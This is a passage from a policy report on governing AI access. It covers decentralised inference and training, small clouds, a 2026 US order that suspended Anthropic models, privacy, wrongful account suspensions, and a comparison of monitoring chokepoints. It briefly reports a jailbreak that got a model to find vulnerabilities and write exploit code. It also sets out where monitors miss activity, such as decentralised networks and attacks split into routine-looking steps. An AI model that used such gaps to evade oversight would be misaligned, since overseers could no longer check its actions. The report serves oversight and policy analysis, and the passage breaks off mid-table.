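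Open-weight models also help defenders. A small security firm can use one if a closed model's classifiers wrongly block it and it does not qualify for trusted access. After the bank attacks, the chairman of South Korea's Financial Services Commission said that banks had no choice but to use AI against AI, and that the government was considering loosening its *network separation* rules, which restrict banks' use of outside AI services. A bank could run an open-weight model inside its separated network without any change to those rules. Independent researchers also need open models, because they can study a model's activations and build better probes only if they can run the model themselves.

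It is less clear how far these benefits justify publishing the latest models. The hospital could probably summarise its records just as well with a model from last year. A bank's security team has a stronger case for a recent model, because it needs to find its own weaknesses before an attacker with the newest open model does. But it could also get a recent model through a trusted-access programme, if it qualified and was willing to let the developer keep its data.

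Supporters of open release also argue that withholding one more model achieves little when others are already available. Ansari cites Gomes's related conclusion that restricting open models without also governing hardware only moves the risk elsewhere. The strength of this argument depends on how much each release adds. A model that performs no better than those already free to download adds almost nothing. But Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81% on the hacking test, even after filtering, compared with 33% for its predecessor, K3, so anyone who had been relying on K3 gained a great deal.

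## Decentralised inference and training: computing without a large provider

Someone who has downloaded a trillion-parameter model but owns only a home computer can run it by pooling machines with other people over the internet, or by renting a server from a small company that does little to check its customers. Pooling is slow for a model this large, at roughly one token a second. Decentralised training has produced working models, but the largest runs have used about a thousandth of the computing power needed to train a leading model, and they relied on organisers who could have stopped them. Small and foreign cloud providers are a bigger gap in monitoring today than decentralised computing.

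### Dividing a model among home computers

A language model passes each token through a fixed sequence of layers. Participants can divide the model by each loading a few consecutive layers on their own machine. The first machine runs its layers and sends the resulting activations to the second, and so on until the last machine produces the next token. Engineers call this *pipeline parallelism*.

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 4 bits (half a byte) each, needs 500 gigabytes. A good consumer graphics card holds 24 gigabytes, so the model fills at least 21 cards and leaves almost no room for the conversation. If each machine takes 50 milliseconds to do its part and pass the result on, every token takes

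21 × 50 milliseconds = 1.05 seconds.

The model generates tokens one at a time, at just over a second each, so an answer of 1,000 tokens takes over 17 minutes. An agent that generates 100,000 tokens during a long task would need 29 hours. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would fill at least 59 cards and take about three seconds per token.

Smaller models need fewer machines and run faster. BigScience advertises up to 6 tokens a second on *Petals*, its volunteer network, for Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, and up to 4 for Falcon with 180 billion. The distance between machines affects speed as much as model size does. A message between machines in one office takes about a millisecond, so the network delay for 21 machines would be about 20 milliseconds. *Mesh LLM* (McKelvey, 2026) describes a tool that pools an organisation's existing machines and can split a model across several of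 them. A company or criminal group with enough machines of its own could use such a tool without any outside provider.

*Batching*, or processing several requests together, makes better use of a long chain but does not shorten anyone's wait. In the example, each machine is idle for most of the 1.05 seconds. If 21 people use the chain at once, each machine can work on a different person's token, and the chain produces 20 tokens a second in total, though each person still gets only about one. Batching therefore suits someone with thousands of independent jobs, such as sorting emails, better than someone running an agent whose every step depends on the last.

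Distance between machines reduces output even for large batches of work. *DeServe* (2025) reports that splitting a model between machines across the United States cut total output by 58% compared with keeping the machines together, because chips sat idle while data was in transit. Better scheduling recovers some of the loss. *Parallax* (2025), running models of up to tens of billions of parameters on real volunteer machines, achieved 1.58 times the output of earlier decentralised systems on average, and 3.6 times at best.

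Some techniques that speed up inference in a data centre fail over the internet. In *speculative decoding*, a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all at once. *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* (2026) found that sending the guesses between machines added so much traffic that the system became slower than one without speculative decoding.

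Mixture-of-experts models reduce the arithmetic for each token but not the delay from passing it between machines. Their layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token, so a model such as Amazon Ergo uses only a small share of its parameters at a time. The token still has to pass through every layer, and therefore through every machine in the chain.

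Placing the experts on different machines would be slower. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) describes an open model with 48 layers that chooses 8 of 384 experts in each layer. If the experts were in different homes, each layer would require a round trip. At 100 milliseconds per round trip, one token would take 4.8 seconds.

### Training on machines that rarely communicate

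Training needs far more memory than inference, because each chip must also store the planned changes to the parameters and a record of earlier changes. *Expert parallelism at hero scale* (Wojdyla, 2026) gives a typical figure of 16 bytes per parameter, 32 times as much as in the inference example. One copy of a trillion-parameter model in training would fill the memory of 667 home graphics cards.

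Communication is the other obstacle. In ordinary *data parallelism*, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and trains it on different text, and the groups exchange and combine their changes after every step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that for a model like DeepSeek V3, with 671 billion parameters, each exchange would take about eight days over home connections that upload 60 megabits a second. Training would require some 235,000 exchanges and last around 5,000 years.

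DiLoCo, a method that Douillard and colleagues published in 2023, makes the exchanges much rarer. It works in rounds:

1. Every machine starts with the same parameters, θ<sub>old</sub>.
2. Each machine trains alone on its own text for up to 500 steps and ends with slightly different parameters, θ<sub>r</sub>.
3. Each machine sends the others its overall change, θ<sub>old</sub> − θ<sub>r</sub>.
4. All the machines average these changes and compute θ<sub>new</sub> = θ<sub>old</sub> − α × (average change), where α sets how far to move.

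If α is 1, the new model is the average of all the separately trained ones. With 500 steps per round, the 5,000 years in Epoch AI's example fall to ten. Sending each number in 4 bits instead of 32 reduces that to about 15 months. Later versions send only the largest changes and save the rest for another round, or send data while the chips keep working.

The averaged model learns less from the same amount of computation, and the shortfall grows with the number of participants. According to Epoch AI, going from one machine to eight is like losing a third of the training compute. If the trend continued, 10,000 participants would need about six times as much computation as a data centre to train an equally good model.

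DiLoCo also requires each participant to hold the whole model, which rules out home computers for large models. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative from the company Pluralis Research that divides the model into a pipeline of stages, as in decentralised inference. It compresses the signals between stages about a hundredfold. Machines that hold the same stage occasionally average a small share of their parameters in the background, so no machine has to stop and wait.

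Large companies can use these methods too. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* calls training *distributed* when one coordinator runs it across several sites, and *decentralised* when a community contributes the machines and there is no central coordinator. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres, and Google did the same for Gemini 1.5. The main attraction is electricity. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* points out that it is hard to supply five gigawatts in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a ten-gigawatt run across a dozen sites, but expects companies to build bigger single sites first. Such a run would be easy to attribute because one company would control it.

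### The largest runs so far

A training run takes roughly 6 × parameters × tokens operations, because each token takes two operations per parameter in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. For a mixture-of-experts model, only the parameters used for each token count. The table uses this formula for Consilience, Covenant-72B and Marin, and published totals for the others.

| Run | Parameters | Training tokens | Total FLOP | Machines |
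|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> | Up to 112 H100s from approved participants |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> | Approved participants' machines |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> | About 17 contributors at a time, generally with eight or more B200s each |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3.1 × 10<sup>22</sup> | About 60 outside machines at a time, plus 44 of the organiser's |
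| Marin 535B-A23B (2026), trained centrally for comparison | 535 billion, 23 billion in use | 18 trillion | 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> | One cluster |

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of the decentralised runs. The contributors' chips alternated between computing for 20 minutes and exchanging results for 70 seconds, so they were busy about 94.5% of the time. The contributors used Nvidia B200s, which are data-centre chips, rather than home computers. Eight B200s have just enough memory to train a 72-billion-parameter model at 16 bytes per parameter.

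The finished model was about as good as Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, it scored 67.1% against 65.6% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, though it did worse on some tests of everyday reasoning. Llama 2 had trained on nearly twice as much text, so the method seems sound. But Llama 2 was well behind OpenAI's models when it came out.

The published batch sizes and timings imply that the run took about 80 days. With an average of 24 participants active, that comes to about 380,000 chip-hours, which would cost $1.5 million if a B200 rents for $4 an hour. In an average round, nearly a third of the work went unused because the organisers kept spare participants ready to replace any who dropped out. At the same rate, a run a thousand times as large would cost $1.5 billion, and sharing the bill among more people would not reduce the total.

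Pluralis-8B was smaller but came closer to training on ordinary people's hardware. Over 40 days between May and June 2026, 330 outside machines took part, most of them with consumer graphics cards, and machines joined and left constantly. Per unit of computing power, the run processed 63% as much text as a cluster of H100s, so it needed about 1.6 times as much computing power to reach the same speed.

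Many of those machines were probably not in people's homes, either. Half had 504 gigabytes or more of ordinary memory, far more than a gaming computer. By late June the most common card was the L40S, a data-centre model. Avraham and colleagues do not describe where contributors got their machines, but these figures suggest that many used rented or institutional servers. If so, compute providers still had a record of the customers.

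In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised training runs used 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> to 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute used for xAI's Grok 4. Compute had been growing about 20-fold a year for decentralised runs and fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years. Neither of the 2026 runs in the table supports the 20-fold trend, since Covenant-72B falls within Epoch AI's earlier range and Pluralis-8B falls below it.

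Growth also depends on how many chips people will contribute. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second at its peak. At that speed, 100 days of training would use 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, about as much as GPT-4's training. Bitcoin's network has about $30 billion of equipment, and a similar investment in AI chips could support a run of 3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. But Bitcoin miners expect to be paid, and a training network would have to find the money to pay its contributors. Epoch AI thinks decentralised projects are unlikely to gather frontier amounts of compute this decade.

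Decentralised groups may have more success improving existing models than training new ones. A group that starts from a strong open-weight model could skip the most expensive stage of training. In reinforcement learning, most of the work is generating attempts at problems, which many machines can do separately with a slightly outdated copy of the model. For INTELLECT-2, the company Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines in this way to train an existing model with 32 billion parameters. But it used a central cluster for INTELLECT-3, a larger run of the same kind.

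### What remains observable

Both of the large 2026 runs had organisers whom an investigator could question or a court could order to stop. In the Pluralis run, a central service called the Authorizer admitted each machine, checked that it was running unmodified software and assigned it to a stage. It issued credentials that expired, so Pluralis could remove a participant by refusing to renew them. Pluralis also kept records of accounts and machines, and it ran the first and last stages entirely on its own hardware. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run was "not decentralized" in the full sense, but they want to remove the need for central coordination.

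They also state that no single party held the whole model. This was true of the contributors, who each received only one stage. But Pluralis had machines at every stage and saved checkpoints to cloud storage, so it could presumably have assembled the whole model.

Covenant-72B relied on different organisations. A validator tested each contribution and chose which to include. Participants exchanged their results through storage run by Cloudflare, an American internet company, which could have closed the accounts. The Bittensor blockchain, a public ledger with no single owner, coordinated the participants and would be harder to shut down. Any intervention would have had to come during training, because the organisers published the finished model for anyone to download.

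Researchers are working on methods that need less coordination. In *SPICE* (2026), each machine exchanges a small share of its parameters with a few others instead of averaging them across all machines. The published tests used a model with 134 million parameters, more than 500 times smaller than Covenant-72B. A network with no validator would still have to deal with participants who submit useless or malicious updates.

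Payments also leave a trail. Contributors to Covenant-72B received rewards through Bittensor, and the model's developers used the public ledger to count at least 70 contributors. The count is a minimum because accounts can change hands. The ledger does not contain names, but contributors who convert their rewards to ordinary money usually use an exchange, and many countries require exchanges to identify their customers. Unpaid volunteers leave no such record.

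Internet traffic is a weaker clue. Pluralis estimates that a contributor might need to send and receive about 113 megabits a second, or 1.2 terabytes a day. An internet provider could notice that much traffic from a house but could not tell from the volume alone that it came from AI training. Investigators could learn more by joining an open network, because the machines have to announce their addresses to find each other.

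Chip sales reveal the most about projects like Covenant-72B, since relatively few companies sell servers with eight B200s. They reveal much less about projects that use gaming cards, which shops sell to millions of people. But a frontier-scale project on consumer hardware would be hard to keep secret, because it could hardly recruit enough contributors without advertising. To reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 100 days, it would need about 135,000 machines like those in the Pluralis run, or about 1,300 times that run's computing power.

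None of these clues reveals what people ask a model. In a decentralised inference network, an organiser may know which machines are serving which layers, but the prompts travel directly between participants. The owner of the machine with the first layers may be able to reconstruct the prompts, so a criminal who uses the network risks exposing a plan to strangers. Those strangers have no duty to report it, and would probably never read the prompts.

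*Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) argues that if developers can break training into pieces that suit consumer machines, networks of small participants could train capable models and remove the bottleneck that compute governance depends on. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* treats a similar possibility as the strongest argument against monitoring chips, and warns that governments could lose the ability to detect frontier training within a decade. Both conclusions depend on decentralised training continuing to scale. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* predicts that large companies will keep their lead, because they can adopt any useful new method and will still have more and better chips.

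Decentralisation also has benefits that monitoring could put at risk. Hospitals or carmakers could help train a shared model without handing their data to a central company, and communities could own models that no single firm controls.

### Small and foreign clouds

A small cloud company is a chokepoint because, like Amazon, it owns or leases its machines, sends invoices and can cut off a customer. That chokepoint may go unused if the company has fewer staff to check customers, needs their money more, or operates under a government that does not require checks. A truly decentralised network, by contrast, may have no company to regulate.

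The small cloud is also far more practical for anyone who wants to use a large open-weight model. A single rented server can hold Amazon Ergo, with no internet delay between layers. Prime Intellect, which built its reputation on decentralised training, now sells inference from its own service. *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust* (Thomas, Müller and Karten, 2026) reports that the company's agents used more than 200 billion tokens from its GLM-5.3 service over two weeks to rewrite a program. That averages about 165,000 tokens a second, far faster than any volunteer network described here.

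Large training runs are also possible outside the biggest American companies. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes how a model with about a trillion parameters was trained on shared public machines in Europe. A public computing centre normally knows who its users are, so computing outside the American clouds may still be monitored. But the November export rule covers only large customers with links to China and a few other countries, so it does not apply to a European fraudster who rents eight chips in Brazil.

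Little public evidence shows how carefully small cloud providers check their customers, so it is hard to estimate how much dangerous use they host. But they already offer fast, cheap access to the strongest open models, while decentralised networks offer slow access to those models or training on a much smaller scale. A regulator with limited staff would therefore do better to start with the small providers, which have owners, bank accounts and data centres.

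## Who controls access: government orders, privacy and wrongful exclusion

A chokepoint gives power to anyone who can give orders to the company that runs it. On June 12, 2026, a letter from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to withdraw two models from all customers worldwide. Central monitoring also exposes private work and lets a company or government shut out innocent people. Better rules could reduce these problems, but the US government had still not published its own rules by mid-October.

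### The order of June 12

The government had first chosen a voluntary approach. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, told agencies to design a scheme for vetting new models. The director of the NSA would use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which ones counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and officials would help choose those partners.

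Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later, on June 9. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had heavier safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 went only to partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme.

The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on June 12. It required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including people inside the United States and Anthropic's own employees. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties and applied "until further notice", according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut everyone off.

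In his letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The letter did not describe the evidence. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

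In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic objected that every developer's safeguards have narrow gaps like this one. If one gap justified recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people, it argued, no developer could release anything new. Anthropic later found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Alex Stamos, a Stanford cybersecurity expert who reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research, also saw no risk beyond those that other public models already posed.

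Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, sets out the government's case. If officials think a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous hacking abilities, the cautious course is to stop access first and settle the technical merits later. That is a good argument for a pause of a few days, but the controls lasted 18 days, although the dispute depended on whether older models could do the same thing, which Anthropic and the government could both test.

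### How access returned

The government restored access in stages and meanwhile asked OpenAI to hold back a new model of its own.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| June 12 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No customers |
| June 26 | Mythos 5 | More than 100 approved American institutions |
| June 26 | GPT-5.6 Sol | About 20 customers |
| July 1 | Fable 5 | The public |
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 Sol | The public |

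Lutnick's second letter, on June 26, lifted the licence requirement for Mythos 5 only for the organisations on an attached list and for foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports. He kept the power to change the list at any time or reinstate the requirement, according to The State of AI.

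OpenAI received no such order, but its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) explains that the company limited the first release to partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", at the government's request. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, describes the government's role more strongly, as approval of each customer. OpenAI complied because it thought this was the fastest route to a wide release, but it objected to such a process as a long-term default, arguing that it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including cyber defenders.

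The government cleared Sol after a review by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC that the treasury secretary, the national cyber director and Lutnick took part, according to Quartz (2026).

Commerce lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on June 30. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists the company's promises: earlier government access to important new models, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and computing power for joint research. Anthropic also trained a classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also interrupts ordinary programmers' harmless coding and debugging more often.

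The end of the licence requirement did not restore the old arrangements. On July 9, Mythos 5 was still limited to a narrow set of American organisations, and Anthropic was consulting the government about admitting more. On July 14, the administration launched Gold Eagle, which *Combined FOIA Requests* (Protect Democracy, 2026) describes as a standing, voluntary structure for coordinating with the AI industry. Three days later, CNBC's sources said that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for their lists of early partners. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House called participation voluntary.

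The June 2 order gives developers little protection against compulsory approval. It says only that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing, so Commerce can still use any power it has under other laws. It also creates no right that a developer could enforce in court. The Center for American Progress argues that the action against Anthropic showed other developers what "voluntary" meant, and points to OpenAI's limited release two weeks later. Developers that saw a competitor lose its newest product overnight have a strong reason to agree to a request.

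### Whether using a model is an export

Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies a company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation about exports that might reach military intelligence services in particular countries. The letter required a licence for every foreigner in the world, regardless of nationality or occupation, and nobody had previously used the regulation that broadly.

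A more basic difficulty is that using Fable 5 does not give someone the model itself. Under export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as a *deemed export*, but only if doing so "releases" the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that users see the model's answers but not its parameters or source code. BIS had long treated cloud computing as outside its rules.

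The government could reply that access amounts to release because a competitor can distil a model from enough of its answers. The essay compares this with ordinary software, whose source code an engineer can sometimes reconstruct from the compiled version. The rules still do not treat giving a foreigner the compiled version as a deemed export, so it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a model count as release.

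The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein has raised another theory, that an individual answer might be controlled technology if it contains information needed to make a controlled item. That theory might cover an answer containing a working cyberweapon, but Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves and everything they might produce, including recipes and tax calculations.

Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the order. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which restored customers' access to the model but did not settle whether the department had the authority to impose them.

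### Privacy

A compute provider's invoice reveals little about anyone's private life, but a year of prompts can reveal an illness, a failing marriage, political opinions or an unannounced product. Ansari notes that monitoring individual queries affects privacy far more directly than monitoring training runs, and that the law on query monitoring is less developed than the technology. People may also avoid sensitive questions if they think someone is watching, and a lawyer preparing a case against the government has particular reason to worry if the system reports to the government.

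The June order gave developers a new reason to identify their users. If Anthropic had known every user's nationality, it could have kept Fable 5 running for Americans. To be ready for another such order, it would have to check the citizenship or residence status of hundreds of millions of people, almost none of whom are suspected of anything.

It is unclear how far the US Constitution protects the privacy of prompts. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a bank's customer had no constitutional privacy right in records the bank kept under the Bank Secrecy Act. But in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court generally required police to get a warrant for a week or more of a phone's location history, partly because such records reveal so much about a person's life. Prompts are like bank records because users give them to a company, but they are also like location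 history because they reveal so much about the user. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts what email and storage companies may disclose, with exceptions for emergencies, but it is unclear how far it covers chatbots.

European law is stricter about what companies may collect. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows them to collect only the personal data they need for a stated purpose, limits its reuse for other purposes, and gives extra protection to information about health, religion and political opinions. Preventing cyberattacks is a legitimate purpose, but a developer would have to explain why it needs to keep everyone's prompts when its classifiers flag so few.

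Passing European text to American agencies is even harder to justify. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice struck down an agreement on transatlantic data transfers because American surveillance law did not adequately limit the authorities' access to the data or give Europeans effective remedies.

The NSA's role adds to these concerns. Its deputy director wants access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). Testing a model does not require reading its users' conversations, and the executive order provides only for access to models. Anthropic's promises to the government go further by covering patterns of misuse by customers, but they do not specify whether a report may name a customer or quote a prompt.

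Developers can reduce the intrusion by having software examine text without any employee reading it, as OpenAI does with Private Safety Processing. The software still examines every customer's text, and somebody has to decide what it looks for. A government could ask the developer to add a new category, such as discussion of a protest, and customers might not know.

Governments that want to follow general trends need even less. *Differential privacy* adds random noise to a statistic so that nobody can tell whether a particular person's data contributed to it. A method M provides this protection if, for any two sets of records D and D′ that differ by one person, and any set of possible results S,

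Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

A smaller ε means more privacy and more noise. Suppose a developer counts the accounts that asked how to exploit a new software flaw, and sets ε to 1. With the standard method, the noise changes the count by about one on average. Officials could easily see a rise from 20 accounts to 400, but could not tell whether a certain journalist was among them. They also could not detect a lone attacker, because a count of one would look much like a count of zero. Finding that attacker requires software or a person to examine the attacker's requests.

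### Wrongful suspension

A mistaken alert does the most harm when it makes a customer lose access, especially if the customer has built a product on one model. On November 24, 2026, an anonymous user of the forum Hacker News wrote that Anthropic had accused their company of distilling Claude and given it 24 hours to prove otherwise. The user said the company trained no models and suspected that its automated tests had caused the accusation.

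Nobody has verified the story. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Destillationsvorwurf gegen einen API-Kunden* that the user did not publish Anthropic's message or post again in the discussion, and that Anthropic had not commented publicly two days later.

A model's developer could plausibly mistake routine software testing for distillation. Companies often send a model the same set of questions after every change to their software and save the answers to check that nothing has broken. A company that runs a 500-question test 20 times a day would send 150,000 requests in 15 days, roughly the number that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek's whole campaign. The content of the questions would help to distinguish testing from distillation, but the decisive difference is what the customer does with the answers, which the developer cannot see.

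A customer can also come under suspicion because of someone else's requests. Several commenters thought a thief might have used the company's API key. Cornelißen cites a September report in which Anthropic describes a market for stolen access, supplied mostly by keys that legitimate customers had accidentally exposed. A thief's requests appear under the victim's name, and customers are responsible under Anthropic's terms for all activity on their accounts.

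Twenty-four hours is very little time for a company to prove that it has not trained a model. Cornelißen recommends separate keys for tests and for the product, detailed records of use, and a saved history of the test code. A large company probably has most of this already, but a three-person start-up may not, and it could lose its access before anyone replies if the message arrives while its only engineer is on a plane.

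Existing appeals offer limited protection because the company that made the decision also reviews it, and OpenAI cannot currently reverse a complete block on an app's user. In Europe, the GDPR gives individuals, but not companies, a right to human review of certain fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. It is unclear whether losing a chatbot account is serious enough to qualify.

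The number of successful appeals would be a poor measure of how often developers wrongly exclude users. Some innocent users will switch to a competitor instead of appealing, and some guilty ones will appeal because they have nothing to lose.

### Power over who may use AI

When officials choose the first users of a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws, they also choose whose software gets repaired first. A bank given access can fix its systems before criminals get a similar model, while a competing bank stays exposed and may never learn why it was left out. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote a bill to regulate AI, objected that officials were deciding company by company, with "No law. No process. No oversight."

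The secrecy continued after the restrictions ended. The administration completed its voluntary framework in August but did not publish it, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that it was still unpublished on October 13. Fortune (2026) reported that the public and much of the industry did not know which models the framework covered, where the thresholds lay or who the trusted partners were. Publishing the hacking test could help attackers or let developers train for it, but that does not justify hiding how officials choose partners or how a rejected company can object.

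Secret criteria also make it impossible to rule out favouritism. In June, Anthropic was suing the government, which had designated the company a national security risk after it raised concerns about the use of AI in war. Trump had suggested that the government might take stakes in AI companies, and Altman confirmed in July that talks about a stake were continuing. A government that owned part of one developer would profit if it delayed a competitor's model, though none of this shows that politics or money influenced the decisions.

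People outside the United States have the least protection. The June 12 order targeted them as a group, and the organisations that regained access to Mythos 5 two weeks later were American. Canadians cannot vote for the officials who decide when a hospital in Canada gets a tool to find weaknesses in its own software. Conner also asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. Foreign customers therefore have a good reason to keep an open-weight model in reserve, even if they have nothing to hide.

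Leaving these decisions to developers would not solve the problem. Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own early partners until July, and they still decide which security firms qualify for riskier features and which resellers may operate. They too have commercial interests and publish only some of their criteria. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but only if a law sets out a transparent and fair process based on technical facts.

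### Due process, audits and narrower orders

Six days after the order, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked for the first steps of such a process. In their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked Lutnick twelve questions, including what evidence he had, whether other public models had the same ability, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem first, what would end the restriction, and who would decide.

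A law could require officials to answer these questions whenever they restrict a model. It could still let them act at once in an emergency, as Loveless's argument requires, but make the order expire after a few days unless they show the developer their evidence and persuade a judge to extend it. The judge could hear classified evidence in private.

Officials and developers would also need a common way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft method scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could use it in an attack, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two, because weaker models could do the same work and the technique was narrow. Developers benefit from low scores,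 so a body such as CAISI should do its own scoring.

Officials could have imposed a narrower restriction by telling Anthropic to block the reported technique, or to send all cybersecurity requests to an older model, while leaving Fable 5 available for everything else. They might have answered that they could not rely on classifiers that Amazon had just bypassed. That would justify broader limits for a while, but it does not explain restricting access by nationality, since an American criminal could use the same prompts. Developers can also use narrower restrictions with customers, by suspending one API key or feature while they investigate instead of closing the whole account.

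Independent audits could measure wrongful suspensions that appeals miss, because a random sample includes people who never appealed. If an auditor re-examined 400 randomly chosen suspended accounts and found that 12 had been suspended wrongly, the estimated error rate would be 3%, with a margin of about 1.7 percentage points either way. However, the auditor needs the requests that led to each suspension, so the developer has to keep that text longer and let more people read it. The developer could limit the intrusion by keeping only the text of suspended accounts and having the auditor read it on the developer's premises.

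Outsiders have had to rely on public-records requests to learn about the government's own programme. Protect Democracy has filed several, and Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, requested the framework itself, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026). Such requests can expose a bad decision, but usually too late to help a company that needed the model that month.

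Limits on data sharing would address the privacy problem more directly. A developer could send agencies technical details of an attack, such as the malicious code or the addresses it came from, without the customer's conversations. An agency would need a court order to get the conversations, except when someone's life was in danger. The law could also forbid the agency to reuse them for unrelated purposes, such as immigration enforcement, and require it to tell the customer once the investigation was over. These limits would slow some investigations, particularly when an attacker had divided the work among several developers' models, because the agency would need an order for each developer.

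## Comparing the chokepoints and how long each can last

Chokepoint monitoring is better at guarding the newest AI abilities than at guarding any one ability over time. The leading developers usually have a model that nobody else can match, and anyone who wants to use it must go through a gateway. Open-weight models match each new ability within months, and a dangerous user can then avoid the gateway. The usefulness of this delay depends largely on what defenders do during it and on whether stricter checks drive dangerous users away sooner.

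### What each chokepoint can do

| Chokepoint | What it sees | What it misses | How fast it can act | What would weaken it most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API gateway | The account, payment details, volume of requests and usually the text | The person behind a shared, stolen or false account, and what the user does with an answer | Refuses a request at once, but an investigation can take days | Open-weight models as capable as the closed ones |
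| Inference-time monitor | The text of an exchange, and the model's activations if the company runs the model | A plan spread over several accounts, and the purpose of a dual-use request | Within a second or so, partway through an answer | Agents that divide an attack into routine-looking steps |
| Intermediary | Its own customers and the requests they send | Its customers' own users, unless the customers label them | Cuts off a customer at once if it wants to, but may be slow to answer a developer's questions | Resellers that hide their customers or never learn who they are |
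| Compute provider with KYC | The customer's verified identity, the number of chips and hours, and often whether the job is training or inference | The text, the training data, the model's purpose and most small jobs | Checks identity before the job starts, but may need weeks to see how large a training run is | More efficient training, which brings dangerous models below the threshold |

The chokepoints suit different dangers because they work at different speeds. If a customer runs 10,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, the total passes the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP after about 29 days. A compute provider that notices then can still stop a 90-day run. Detection that takes weeks would be far too late to stop someone who rents eight chips for a weekend to break into a bank. An inference-time monitor could interrupt that person within seconds, but only if a company that uses one is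 running the model.

The weaknesses in the last column also develop at different speeds. One open-weight release can undermine every gateway overnight. The computation needed for a given ability falls more gradually, which gives regulators time to adjust a threshold.

### How well the available tools hold up

Ansari's taxonomy, from September 2026, covers 20 mechanisms for governing inference. Six monitor what a model is doing, for example by counting tokens. Seven verify that the monitoring records are true, and seven enforce rules, for example by limiting requests. Ansari judged each mechanism's readiness from documents that Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had published by May 2026. The basic technology for fifteen of them is already in commercial use. Two more could be ready in two or three years, two need perhaps five to ten years of research, and one is speculative.

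The companies built most of those fifteen mechanisms for billing, preventing abuse or allocating computing capacity. Before relying on them, a regulator would need stronger evidence that they work against people who try to defeat them. Ansari therefore rated all 20 mechanisms again, against adversaries with different roles and resources. The table shows how many Ansari considers adequate against two of the four roles.

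| Adversary | Low capability | Medium capability | High capability |
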